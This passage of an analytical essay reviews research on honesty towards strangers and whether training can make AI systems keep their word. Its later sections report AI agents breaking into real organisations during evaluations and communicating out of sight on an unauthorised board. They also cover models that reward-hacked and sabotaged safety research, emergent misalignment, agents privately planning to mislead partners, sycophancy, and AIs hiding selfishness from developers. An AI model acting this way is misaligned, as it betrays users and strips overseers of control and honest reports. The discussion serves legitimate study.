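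Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* by repeating the experiment in China and also checking whether they could get the wallets back. As before, few employees sent an email, but many more had kept the wallet safe. Employees in more collectivist provinces were more likely to have kept it safe. The original ranking of countries therefore partly reflects different ideas about what to do with a lost wallet, and perhaps how often people use email at work. The finding about the effect of money is more reliable because it compares employees within the same country.

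The wallet experiment comes closest of these to testing trustworthiness. The employee has taken charge of the wallet at another person's request, often as part of her job. But she has made no explicit promise, and the owner doesn't know he is depending on her.

### Relatives, strangers and enemies

These studies concern people with no personal tie to each other. A Hadza forager who gives an anonymous partner a fifth of the money may share meat with the whole camp that evening. Henrich thinks cash and anonymity lead players to apply whatever rules their society has for people outside lasting relationships. A low offer is therefore not evidence that someone would let down their relatives.

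Loyalty to relatives can make someone less trustworthy to others. An official who promises his sister that he will give his nephew a job, and then does so, keeps his word to her but fails the public that employs him. A corruption index records only his failure to the public. Karen Jones's account allows for conflicts like this.

In large societies, people depend on strangers all the time. *Trust and Cooperation* gives the example of driving through a green light, believing that other drivers will stop at the red one. Most drivers do this without thinking of it as trust, but it would be impossible in a society where people felt bound only to those they knew.

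The trust game measures trustworthiness towards strangers most directly, and its results vary less clearly between regions. In the replications that Johnson and Mislin collected, responders returned on average about 37% of the money available to them. Senders gave less in Africa than in North America. How much responders returned depended on details such as whether the experimenter doubled or tripled the money and whether the responders were students. A difference between two countries may therefore come from how the research teams ran the game.

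None of this research tests how people treat promises to outsiders. People almost everywhere recognise promises, but some cultures don't extend them to outsiders. Societies with elaborate contract law have also sometimes broken their word to outsiders.

The United States signed a treaty with the Sioux at Fort Laramie in 1868, after the Lakota and their allies had forced the army to abandon its forts on the Bozeman Trail. The treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and required three quarters of their adult men to sign any later sale of land. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. By 1877 the army had defeated most of the Lakota, and Congress took the hills even though only about a tenth of the men had signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

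The timing fits the calculation about a trader who becomes strong enough to seize the goods. The United States made the promise when fighting was expensive and broke it once fighting had become cheap and the land valuable. Americans sued each other over broken contracts throughout this period, so they knew what a promise was. But the Lakota were outsiders and also much weaker, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The 1980 judgment is evidence that a society can come to recognise a wrong against people it once felt free to cheat.

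### Markets, religion, kinship and institutions

Researchers have proposed several causes for these differences, and Henrich favours markets as the explanation. People who buy and sell every day benefit if strangers can expect fair treatment from each other, so communities with such norms would prosper and others would copy them. However, individuals who traded more were mostly no more generous than their neighbours. In the first round, people who worked for wages made much the same offers as others in six societies, and clearly higher ones only among the Orma of Kenya. Henrich can answer that communities share norms, so even a villager who never goes to market learns them. But fair-minded communities may also attract more trade, and Henrich and colleagues accepted in 2005 that they could not tell which caused which.

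Religion may also explain some of the differences. Christianity and Islam teach that a god watches how believers treat others, and in the second round their followers gave about six percentage points more in the dictator game than other participants. However, 89% of the participants belonged to one of these religions, and the rest lived in only a few places. The effect disappeared when Henrich's team controlled for continent, and they call their conclusion about religion tentative.

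The medieval Western Church banned marriage between cousins, at times even distant ones. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue that this broke up clans, so people had to find spouses, business partners and help outside the family. Populations with longer exposure to the Western Church have weaker kinship ties, and their members are on average more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. The theory could explain why loyalty to kin and fairness to strangers sometimes conflict. But the Church also brought schools, monasteries and written law, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the marriage ban.

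Finally, good institutions may make people honest. Where officials take bribes and neighbours evade tax, a small lie about a die roll is easier to excuse. Gächter and Schulz found that students also claimed less in countries whose rulers had been under tighter legal constraints in the 1890s. The students' behaviour can't have caused those constraints, but their great-grandparents' honesty might have. Gächter and Schulz think norms and institutions may shape each other.

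All four proposals rest on comparisons between places that differ in many ways at once. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so 23 countries provide fewer than 23 independent pieces of evidence.

### What migrants take with them

Studying migrants and their descendants helps separate the effects of upbringing from those of present surroundings. In *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc found that how much Americans trust other people still depends partly on which country their ancestors came from. Families must be passing something on. It is probably not genetic, because Algan and Cahuc also found that inherited trust depended on when people's ancestors left, and a country's genes change very little in a few decades.

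In *When in Rome, Do as the Romans Do*, Peter Thisted Dinesen and Marc Hooghe (2010) found that immigrants in Western Europe also adapt, moving towards the level of trust that is normal in their new country. This can't be a genetic change. But both studies used surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted, and someone who moves to a more honest country has good reason to answer yes, even if she is no more honest than before.

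Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) studied behaviour instead in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could park illegally in New York and ignore the fines. Those from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid, although all had the same immunity. The city then began to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with unpaid fines, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The diplomats had brought their habits with them, but a strong enough incentive removed nearly all of the difference in their behaviour, so an observer who saw only the later years would have thought them equally law-abiding.

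### How culture can change genes

These differences rule out a fixed, inherited disposition to treat strangers fairly, but not an inherited readiness to learn norms. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich argue that culture could have produced that readiness through gene-culture coevolution. On this theory, culture changed the conditions in which people lived, and those conditions determined which genes spread.

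The clearest example of a cultural practice changing human genes is dairying. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk after infancy, and so did nearly all early humans. Once some societies kept cattle, adults who could digest fresh milk had an extra source of food and left more descendants. The genetic variants that allow this became common among dairying peoples in northern Europe and parts of East Africa, though the mutations differ between the two regions.

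Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think something similar happened with norms. People copied each other imperfectly, so groups ended up with different rules. Groups whose rules helped them cooperate grew, conquered other groups or were copied by them. Within each group, people who broke the rules lost allies and marriage partners, so selection would have favoured people who learned norms readily. Such people could sustain more demanding rules, which would have strengthened the selection. The inherited readiness to learn norms would be old and common to all humans, while the differences between the Machiguenga and people in Missouri would be recent and cultural.

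The experiments contradict any theory on which fairness to strangers is innate, because such a theory predicts roughly the same behaviour everywhere. Cecilia Heyes's theory that children build their norm psychology with general learning abilities predicts the differences between societies as well as coevolution does. Coevolution also predicts that humans inherit something specialised for a world that already had norms. If so, children should learn arbitrary social rules more readily than equally complicated facts unrelated to how people should behave, and some genetic variants that influence how people learn norms should have spread only after norms existed.

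Nobody has yet confirmed this last prediction. Geneticists can identify the variants that let adults drink milk and estimate when they spread, but they know of no comparable variant for keeping promises, and such a complicated trait probably depends on many genes with tiny effects. It is also hard to say when the selection would have begun, because norms leave no physical remains to date. Experiments with children, like the one Heyes suggests, are a more practical test.

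If the coevolution account is right, a child needs both her society's lessons and an inherited readiness to internalize them. A machine that learns from human writing receives many of the same lessons, but it would have to get that readiness some other way.

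## Whether training can give an AI system a motive to keep its word

Like parents, developers set examples for language models, encourage some behaviour and correct the rest, though training a model differs from raising a child. Some writers think such training could give a machine a motive to keep its word. Others think humans have that motive because of an accident of evolution that training won't repeat, or because they belong to a group that includes no machines.

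### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers usually adjust them in several steps:

1. *Predicting text.* The model receives a passage, mostly written by people, and gives a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 for 0.5. A procedure called gradient descent works out how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.
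2. *Copying good answers.* The developer continues in the same way with conversations in which an assistant answers as the developer would like.
3. *Learning from ratings.* The model writes several answers to a request, and people or another model choose the better ones. A scoring model learns to predict these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
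4. *Applying written principles.* Some developers also describe the character they want the model to have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a document in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to generate training examples and to rank answers.

The first step teaches a model a lot about promises. To predict the text of novels, court records and family quarrels, it has to learn who makes promises, which excuses people accept and how they react to betrayal. But it also has to predict fraudulent emails, so it can write like a swindler or a loyal friend. The later steps make it much more likely to write like a helpful assistant.

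The score in the third step only determines how the model's parameters change. People often call this a reward, but the model doesn't receive it as a child receives a smile. Training produces some disposition that led to high-scoring answers, but this needn't be a desire for high scores, because several very different dispositions could have led to such answers.

### Knowing a norm, following it and being moved by it

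A swindler knows that people should keep their promises but doesn't follow this norm. If Nora keeps her promise to feed Sam's cat because she fears gossip, she both knows the norm and follows it. She is moved by the norm only if she feeds the cat because she promised to, or because Sam is counting on her.

Language models know norms in the sense that they can state and apply them. Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce, at length, a document about its own values. The document wasn't in the instructions the model received at the start of a conversation, and Anthropic later confirmed that the model had learned it in training. But knowing a norm may not give a model a motive to follow it, just as a swindler might be able to recite the law on fraud and still break it.

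It is less obvious what it would take for a norm to motivate a machine. Ryan would require the machine to have feelings or to be responsible for what it does. Karen Jones's account would require it to treat someone's dependence on it as a compelling reason to do what she is relying on it to do, even when it could better achieve its other goals by letting her down. Having feelings isn't part of this condition, so a machine could in principle meet it whether or not it was conscious.

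The motive also wouldn't be fake just because it was trained into an AI system. Parents teach children to keep promises, and we don't conclude that those children grow up only pretending to care about keeping their word.

### Honour as a shortcut

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will produce such a motive. Their argument starts from how humans came to have it:

1. Keeping promises benefits people who make deals again and again, because it gives them a good reputation.
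2. This benefit lies far in the future, and natural selection has trouble finding genes that make people keep their word only when their reputation is at stake. It was easier to evolve a general dislike of lying and cheating.
3. Humans therefore sometimes keep promises when they gain nothing by it, and a few have even chosen death over dishonour.
4. Gradient descent works differently from natural selection and is unlikely to find the same shortcut.
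5. A capable AI will get the practical benefits of honour in some other way, without valuing promises for their own sake.

They compare honour to curiosity. An AI that needs to learn new things will find some way to explore, but they see no reason to expect it to enjoy murder mysteries.

Soares made a similar argument about kindness in 2022. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a record of honesty, or a mind that others could easily read, might have worked too. Human empathy may also depend on a quirk of the brain. If people use the same machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain will hurt a little. An AI could understand people well without that overlap.

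Soares adds that a motive could disappear even after training had instilled it. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind to people it can see through its camera but not to people far away. It could resolve this inconsistency by being kind to everyone or by giving up kindness. A human would probably choose to be kind to everyone, but Soares thinks an AI might reason about such conflicts differently.

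The fourth step of the argument is the most disputed. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI safety, points out that developers are trying to make AIs kind, whereas humans evolved without anyone aiming for kindness. Developers also train models to imitate people who are often kind, and models get good ratings for kindness to humans. Christiano then uses Soares's list of accidents against him, arguing that if many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have had helpful accidents of their own.

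Soares replies that an AI could care about weaker beings in many ways, most of them no use to us. For example, it might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar with promises. Even if training an AI on examples of kept deals led it to value something, they think what it valued would be as far from keeping promises as ice cream is from having children. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because such food helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they now satisfy that taste with desserts such as ice cream.

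Christiano's point about imitation seems to me the strongest of these objections. A language model learns from billions of pages written by people who already have a sense of honour, whereas evolution had to produce that sense from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this, saying that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people and this "mask" still largely controls what they do. They expect the mask to fail in a superintelligence. They also think we should regard the superintelligence as a different person from the weaker AI that made the promise, and they note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

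So a current model that kept its word would not refute them. Christiano also partly agrees with them, since he thinks an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it in situations where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

Research on humans can test only the first three steps. If Cecilia Heyes is right that children learn to care about norms mainly through general learning processes, evolution may not have given humans a special shortcut to this motive, and machines have less to reproduce. If Chudek and Henrich are right, evolution supplied more of the motive. But we could not infer from either result what gradient descent produces.

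### Motives that people learn from their culture

Matthew Barnett, who wants AIs to have some legal rights, thinks people learn most of their cooperative behaviour. In the discussion below his 2024 post, he accepts that some human motives are inborn, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. But he argues that people had to invent property, contracts and banks, which spread because they worked, and only later came to feel that they ought to respect property and honour contracts. He concludes that rational AIs facing similar problems should adopt similar motives.

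Barnett's critic in the discussion agrees that culture supplies the norms, but says that almost everyone is born with a strong drive to follow them. People want to do what the people they respect would approve of, and they experience this as wanting to do the right thing. The critic says that it doesn't occur to him to steal, so he doesn't work out whether theft would pay and then reject it as too risky. He also doubts that Barnett knows how rarely crime pays, since honest people never put months of effort into learning how to get away with it.

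This matters for Barnett's proposal because institutions also depend on the drive. If one person in a hundred lacks it, the other 99 will disapprove of cheats and punish them, even when doing so harms their own interests. But if 99 in a hundred lacked it, most police officers, judges and tax inspectors would be looking for ways to profit from their positions. A legal system that keeps humans fairly honest might therefore not work in a society made up mostly of AIs.

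Evidence from human societies supports part of each view. How fairly people treat strangers varies too much between societies for them to inherit this fairness fully formed. Diplomats in New York from less corrupt countries left fewer parking fines unpaid, even when nobody could make them pay, which suggests that culture can teach more than prudence. But many people with psychopathy are taught the usual moral lessons and never come to care about them, so something in the learner must turn the lessons into a motive.

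Barnett's conclusion also goes further than his argument supports. A rational AI that faced the same problems as human traders would have reason to adopt the same strategies, but it could drop them whenever they stopped being useful. Barnett himself says that many students began to cheat with ChatGPT because it worked, and honesty that lasts only until cheating works is a weak form of cooperation. An AI would become morally trustworthy only if it came to value the strategy for its own sake, as Barnett says people did with contracts, and he doesn't explain why a machine would do the same.

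Training might supply a substitute for the human drive, because the rating step rewards whatever people approve of. But an assistant that has learned to win approval may tell people what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that all five leading assistants they tested tended to do this. Human raters also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A friend like this may tell Sam that the cat is fine when it isn't.

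### Corrections that nobody writes down

A different objection is that people can trust each other because groups correct those who misbehave, not because of individuals' motives. Members of a group feel uneasy about a cheat, remember what he did, gossip about him and sometimes punish him. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, people paid to punish free riders even though they gained no money from it, and cooperation collapsed without such punishment.

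Much of this works through feelings nobody has put into words. A company's written rules are adequate because an employee who faces a case the rules don't cover will feel that something is wrong. According to the objection, an AI gets only the rules, with no guilt or fear of exclusion to fill the gaps and no standing in the group to lose.

Groups sustain a lot of everyday honesty, but people who behave well only because others would punish them are cooperating weakly. Training can also pass on more than the objection implies. A rater can prefer one answer to another without being able to say why, and the scoring model will still learn from her choice. Training text also contains much more than a list of rules, since novels and online arguments record how people react to a betrayal.

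The point about having nothing to lose is harder to answer, because an agent that no one can shame or exclude lacks a restraint that people have. It may also lack some of their temptations, since people mostly break promises to get money, comfort or status. But an agent that is working hard towards a goal is tempted to break any promise that gets in the way.

### Natural selection or domestication

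Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition will make AIs selfish whatever their developers intend. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits help them survive and multiply. Hendrycks argued that AIs meet these conditions because they differ from each other, new versions inherit features of old ones, and companies copy what succeeds and abandon what fails. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AIs.

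Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet most dogs are gentle because breeders stop aggressive ones from reproducing. Selection tends to favour selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals multiply, whereas developers choose which AI systems do. Boudry and Friederich therefore call present AI systems domesticated. Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed machines to kill. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would have "gone feral", and Hendrycks's warning would apply.

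Fierce competition between companies doesn't have to make their products ruthless. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) gives the example of airlines, which became much safer because passengers insist on safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But everyone hears about a plane crash, whereas a customer may never find out that an AI agent neglected her interests, so she wouldn't know to take her business elsewhere.

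Breeders have the same problem, as they can select only for what they notice. An AI that understood how its developers were selecting might hide its selfishness and be selected anyway. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument is about origins, but it is less help to a developer, who needs to know whether her system is deceiving her, whatever the cause.

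Dogs are nevertheless a useful precedent. People selectively bred a wild animal until many of its descendants had something like goodwill towards humans. Boudry admits that the change isn't complete, since dogs still bite and resist going to the vet after thousands of years. The comparison is also limited because dogs can't make promises.

Michael Tomasello thinks the ability to make joint commitments rests on several older abilities. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he describes an agent as something that pursues a goal, decides how to pursue it in the circumstances, and checks whether its actions are working. He thinks early vertebrates could pursue goals in this way, early mammals and then early apes developed more complex forms of agency, and early humans added shared agency. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) suggests that people who want more human-like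 AI could learn from this sequence, in which agency shared through language comes last.

Developers have built language models in almost the opposite order from evolution, starting with language and adding goals and tools later. If shared agency depends on the forms of agency that evolved before it, a model might talk fluently about "our plan" without sharing a goal with anyone. But evolution's order may not be the only one possible. And advice on making artificial agents more like natural ones would be pointless if machines could never acquire anything that natural agents have.

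### Describing a trustworthy character

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains that the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because training a model in one narrow behaviour often changes its behaviour more widely. Suppose Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone discussed their emotions, even when this wasn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that Claude might generalise from this and become the sort of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person it is talking to.

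Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. The Nora who fears gossip would not do this. Anthropic also wants Claude to raise doubts before starting a task instead of abandoning it halfway, just as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop in the middle. This resembles Hawley's view that trustworthy people are careful about which commitments they take on. Finally, Anthropic hopes that Claude will be trustworthy because it cares about the outcome, "not because it's told to."

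These are a company's hopes for its own product, and don't show that the training works. A model that learns from a description of a trustworthy character first learns what such a character would do. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, claims only that explaining the reasons for the values makes training more likely to instil them, and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short.

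Anthropic also asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values for now, so that people can still correct it if its values turn out to be bad. Anthropic accepts that this may mean restricting a trustworthy model, because nobody can yet verify that a model is trustworthy. This priority could also make Claude let a user down. If Claude had promised to watch a flight price overnight and Anthropic paused it, Claude shouldn't resist, and the customer might miss her chance to cancel her hotel. In that case Claude, like Jones's spy, couldn't be trustworthy towards everyone, but Anthropic has at least published Claude's order of priorities in advance.

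### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest evidence that narrow training can change a model broadly comes from a case where the change was harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model didn't. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

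They also ran a version in which the code was just as flawed, but the user had asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. That training did not make the model misaligned in other ways. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change, and it seems to have mattered that writing it betrayed the user.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar pattern later in 2025. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training, and it also began to behave badly in other ways, such as sabotaging AI safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

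A plausible explanation is that human text links these kinds of behaviour. In stories and in life, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's work is often malicious in other ways too, so a model that learns to write like such a person in one situation becomes more likely to do so in others. If so, training can alter something more general than a rule about code, and good behaviour might spread in the same way. A model that learned to keep its word in a few kinds of task, for reasons that also applied to many others, might keep it in those too.

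But the same results show how easily training can undo such a disposition. A few thousand coding examples disturbed what GPT-4o had learned from far more training, and researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely repair a model damaged in this way. "Character" is also too strong a word for a tendency to give bad answers to one question in five and ordinary answers to the rest.

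These experiments don't show whether a norm can motivate a model, either. Raters score answers, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons. One might keep its promise because the user is counting on it, and another because keeping promises tends to please raters. They will get the same score on every task where raters like the honest answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to find situations where a model could please its raters or reach its goal by breaking its word.

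## How AI systems behave when others depend on them

Researchers have studied such situations in economic games, where they control what a model can gain by letting someone down. Developers have also come across them by accident while testing what their agents can do. The results are mixed. In one set of games, bots treated people better than other people did. But in 2026, agents that leading developers were testing broke into the systems of real organisations.

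### Choosing between people and bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, had 675 people play a version of the trust game in which two candidates compete for a selector's investment. In each round, the selector had 10 points and could keep them or invest them all in one candidate, who then received 30. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question, and each wrote a reply. Each candidate also decided how many of the 30 points to return if chosen. The groups of three changed every round, so no candidate could build up a reputation.

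Some of these small societies contained only people. In the others, half the candidates were bots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave each bot the rules and an invented personality, but no advice on how to play and no memory of earlier rounds. In the first experiment, they didn't tell participants that there were any bots. The mixed societies produced these averages:

| | Bots | Human candidates |
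|---|---|---|
| Points returned, out of 30 | 19.1 | 11.4 |
| Points the selectors expected | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| Length of message, in characters | 120 | 48 |
| Share of investments received | 47% | 53% |

A selector who invested in a bot nearly doubled her points, while one who invested in a person barely got her points back. The bots' long messages also made them easy to spot. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a longer account of the research by the same team, reports that a selector who always picked the longer reply would have made the most profitable choice in about 76% of rounds. The selectors made that choice in only 63% of rounds, even in the second half of the game.

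Jiang and colleagues think the selectors mixed up bot and human candidates, so that a generous return from a bot raised their expectations of people and a stingy return from a person lowered their expectations of bots. By the last round, the selectors expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned 9.7.

In the second experiment, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, and half the groups saw an icon that showed which ones were. The icon put the bots at a disadvantage at first, as human candidates got 59% of the investments in the first two rounds. But it also let the selectors learn about each kind of candidate separately, and in the last five rounds human candidates got only 42%.

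A third experiment, which brought the total to 975 people, ran for 18 rounds instead of 10. Late in the game, selectors chose bots more often than people even without the icons. So people can learn to prefer undisclosed bots, but they learn slowly, and some selectors stopped investing altogether.

An earlier experiment was more discouraging. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a bot was better than people at getting others to cooperate when it posed as a person. When people knew it was a bot, they cooperated less, and this didn't change over 50 rounds. Jiang's selectors had the advantage of being able to compare bots and people side by side and read what the candidates wrote. Being able to read messages seems to matter, since in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), one exchange of messages before play raised people's cooperation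 with an AI partner from 49% to 84%, about as high as with a human partner.

By the usual measure, Jiang's bots were more trustworthy than the people. Their returns also matched their promises more closely, which the standard trust game can't test because it has no promises. In the all-human societies, candidates made a promise in about 60% of their replies and often broke it, particularly in later rounds.

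But the bots probably gave up nothing they wanted by keeping a promise. The human candidates earned a bonus in proportion to their points, so each point they returned cost them money. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as humans do, which makes games like this hard to interpret. The bots were much like the chimpanzee who sent back food she couldn't eat. Their behaviour was good for the selectors, but it doesn't show what they would do if they were tempted to break a promise.

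### What makes a model cooperate

Games between models avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can see whether a model pursues its own score at a partner's expense. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had several models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). In each round, both players scored 8 if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player scored 10 and the other scored nothing.

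GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the research began, never cooperated again if the other player defected in the first round, even when that player cooperated from then on. Akata and colleagues changed the names of the options, the cover story and the currency, and GPT-4 still rarely cooperated after a defection. When they told it that the other player would defect only once, it defected in every round. But when they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

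GPT-4's choices were defensible because both players knew that round ten was the last. If the end had been uncertain, the condition for the weekly traders would have applied, and cooperation would have been worthwhile for any player who gave the next round at least (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4 of the weight of the present one. So a model that defects in this game may be selfish, or it may only be giving the standard textbook answer.

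More reasoning can push models further towards that answer. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it replies. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared such models with more direct ones from the same developers. In one test, each model played a single round of a public goods game 100 times, with four players and a shared pool that the experimenters doubled:

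| Direct model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | DeepSeek R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Extended thinking | 93 |

The models in each row may differ in more than reasoning, so a second test is better evidence. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o itself work through 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o had written those steps, and one list it produced ended with an instruction to ensure the player's self-interest. Reasoning that starts from such a list will favour keeping the money. Claude's small change also suggests that reasoning doesn't have to make a model selfish.

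Groups earned less when their players were selfish. When Li and Shirado ran the game for ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

### The last round

The last round of a repeated game distinguishes weak from strong cooperation, because the other player has no later round in which to punish defection. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

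Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth and final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, whereas people usually do so only 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but he admits that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end.

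Another of his findings supports the explanation that the model cooperates in the last round out of habit. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and under 5% of the time after its partner had defected. This is close to Tit for Tat, and a player who follows Tit for Tat without considering that the game is about to end will cooperate in the last round with anyone who cooperated in the round before. Returning a partner's cooperation when they can no longer retaliate is still better than exploiting them, but habit would produce the same choices as commitment.

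Affonso's figures also call for some caution. The most advanced models played each game only once against each opponent, and the opponents were fixed strategies, not people counting on them. He describes about 57,900 trials in his methods but reports a total of 51,906. This probably doesn't account for the large differences between models, but it might affect the exact percentages.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

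In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents play together for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a nonbinding announcement to the others about what it would do, and then acted. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game don't require players to announce what they will do.

The same model could be scrupulous in one game and hardly ever truthful in another:

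| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Payoffs explain some of this. Claude and GPT-5.2 had their lowest rates in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. A player who secretly makes less effort can lower its own reward too, so honesty is often in its interest. GPT-5.2 had its highest rate in a game about diners who split a bill equally, where each gains by ordering the expensive dish because the others pay most of its cost. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and ended up with 2 points each when they could have had 3.

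When GPT-5.2's agents broke their announcements in the diners' game, they ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one. Llama's agents broke theirs slightly more often, but they ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, which left everyone better off. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't always mean a high rate of betrayal.

Some models' honesty changed with experience. In the first round of the diners' game, before they had seen any results, all the Claude agents acted against what they had announced, but only 6% did in the second. GPT-5.2 became less honest over the rounds of a game in which one player has to make a sacrifice for the rest.

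In the games where models broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the breaches were already in the model's private plan. Shi and colleagues warn that the plan is only more text from the model and may not reflect what determined its action. The procedure may also have encouraged lying, since each agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would announce.

In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. People sometimes have the same problem, as when one friend says "I'll try to come" as a polite refusal and the other hears a promise. Such misunderstandings between AI agents that trade on behalf of customers could cost a lot of money.

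### What models expect of others

A model's behaviour also depends on what it has learned to expect. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. One copy's texts described users as mostly wanting to help others, and another's described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. The copies then played the sender in a trust game, with $10 to send.

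The copy that had read about exploiters was suspicious of people in particular. After ten exchanges with little return, it sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. This resembles the behavior of the people who wanted better odds from a person than from a lottery. A second model showed a weaker pattern, sending $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

Sending money shows an agent's trust in others, not its own trustworthiness, but Kumar and colleagues also tested how the agents treated others. They had one suspicious agent share a limited resource with four ordinary ones. All 15 groups used up the resource within a simulated year, and in every run the suspicious agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When the suspicious agent was replaced by one that had read about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups made the resource last.

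Agents can also come to rely on each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports how often six models checked a partner's work. Claude Opus checked 4.9 times per game when it had no history with the partner, but only 1.3 times once the partner had a clean record. Gemini Flash barely reduced its checking. After a failure in the first game, the more trusting models kept checking, though they checked less again later.

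### Agents at work

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation would score them.

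Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. It disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The misconfiguration makes it harder to judge how far the models were at fault, because a model may not identify its target as real.

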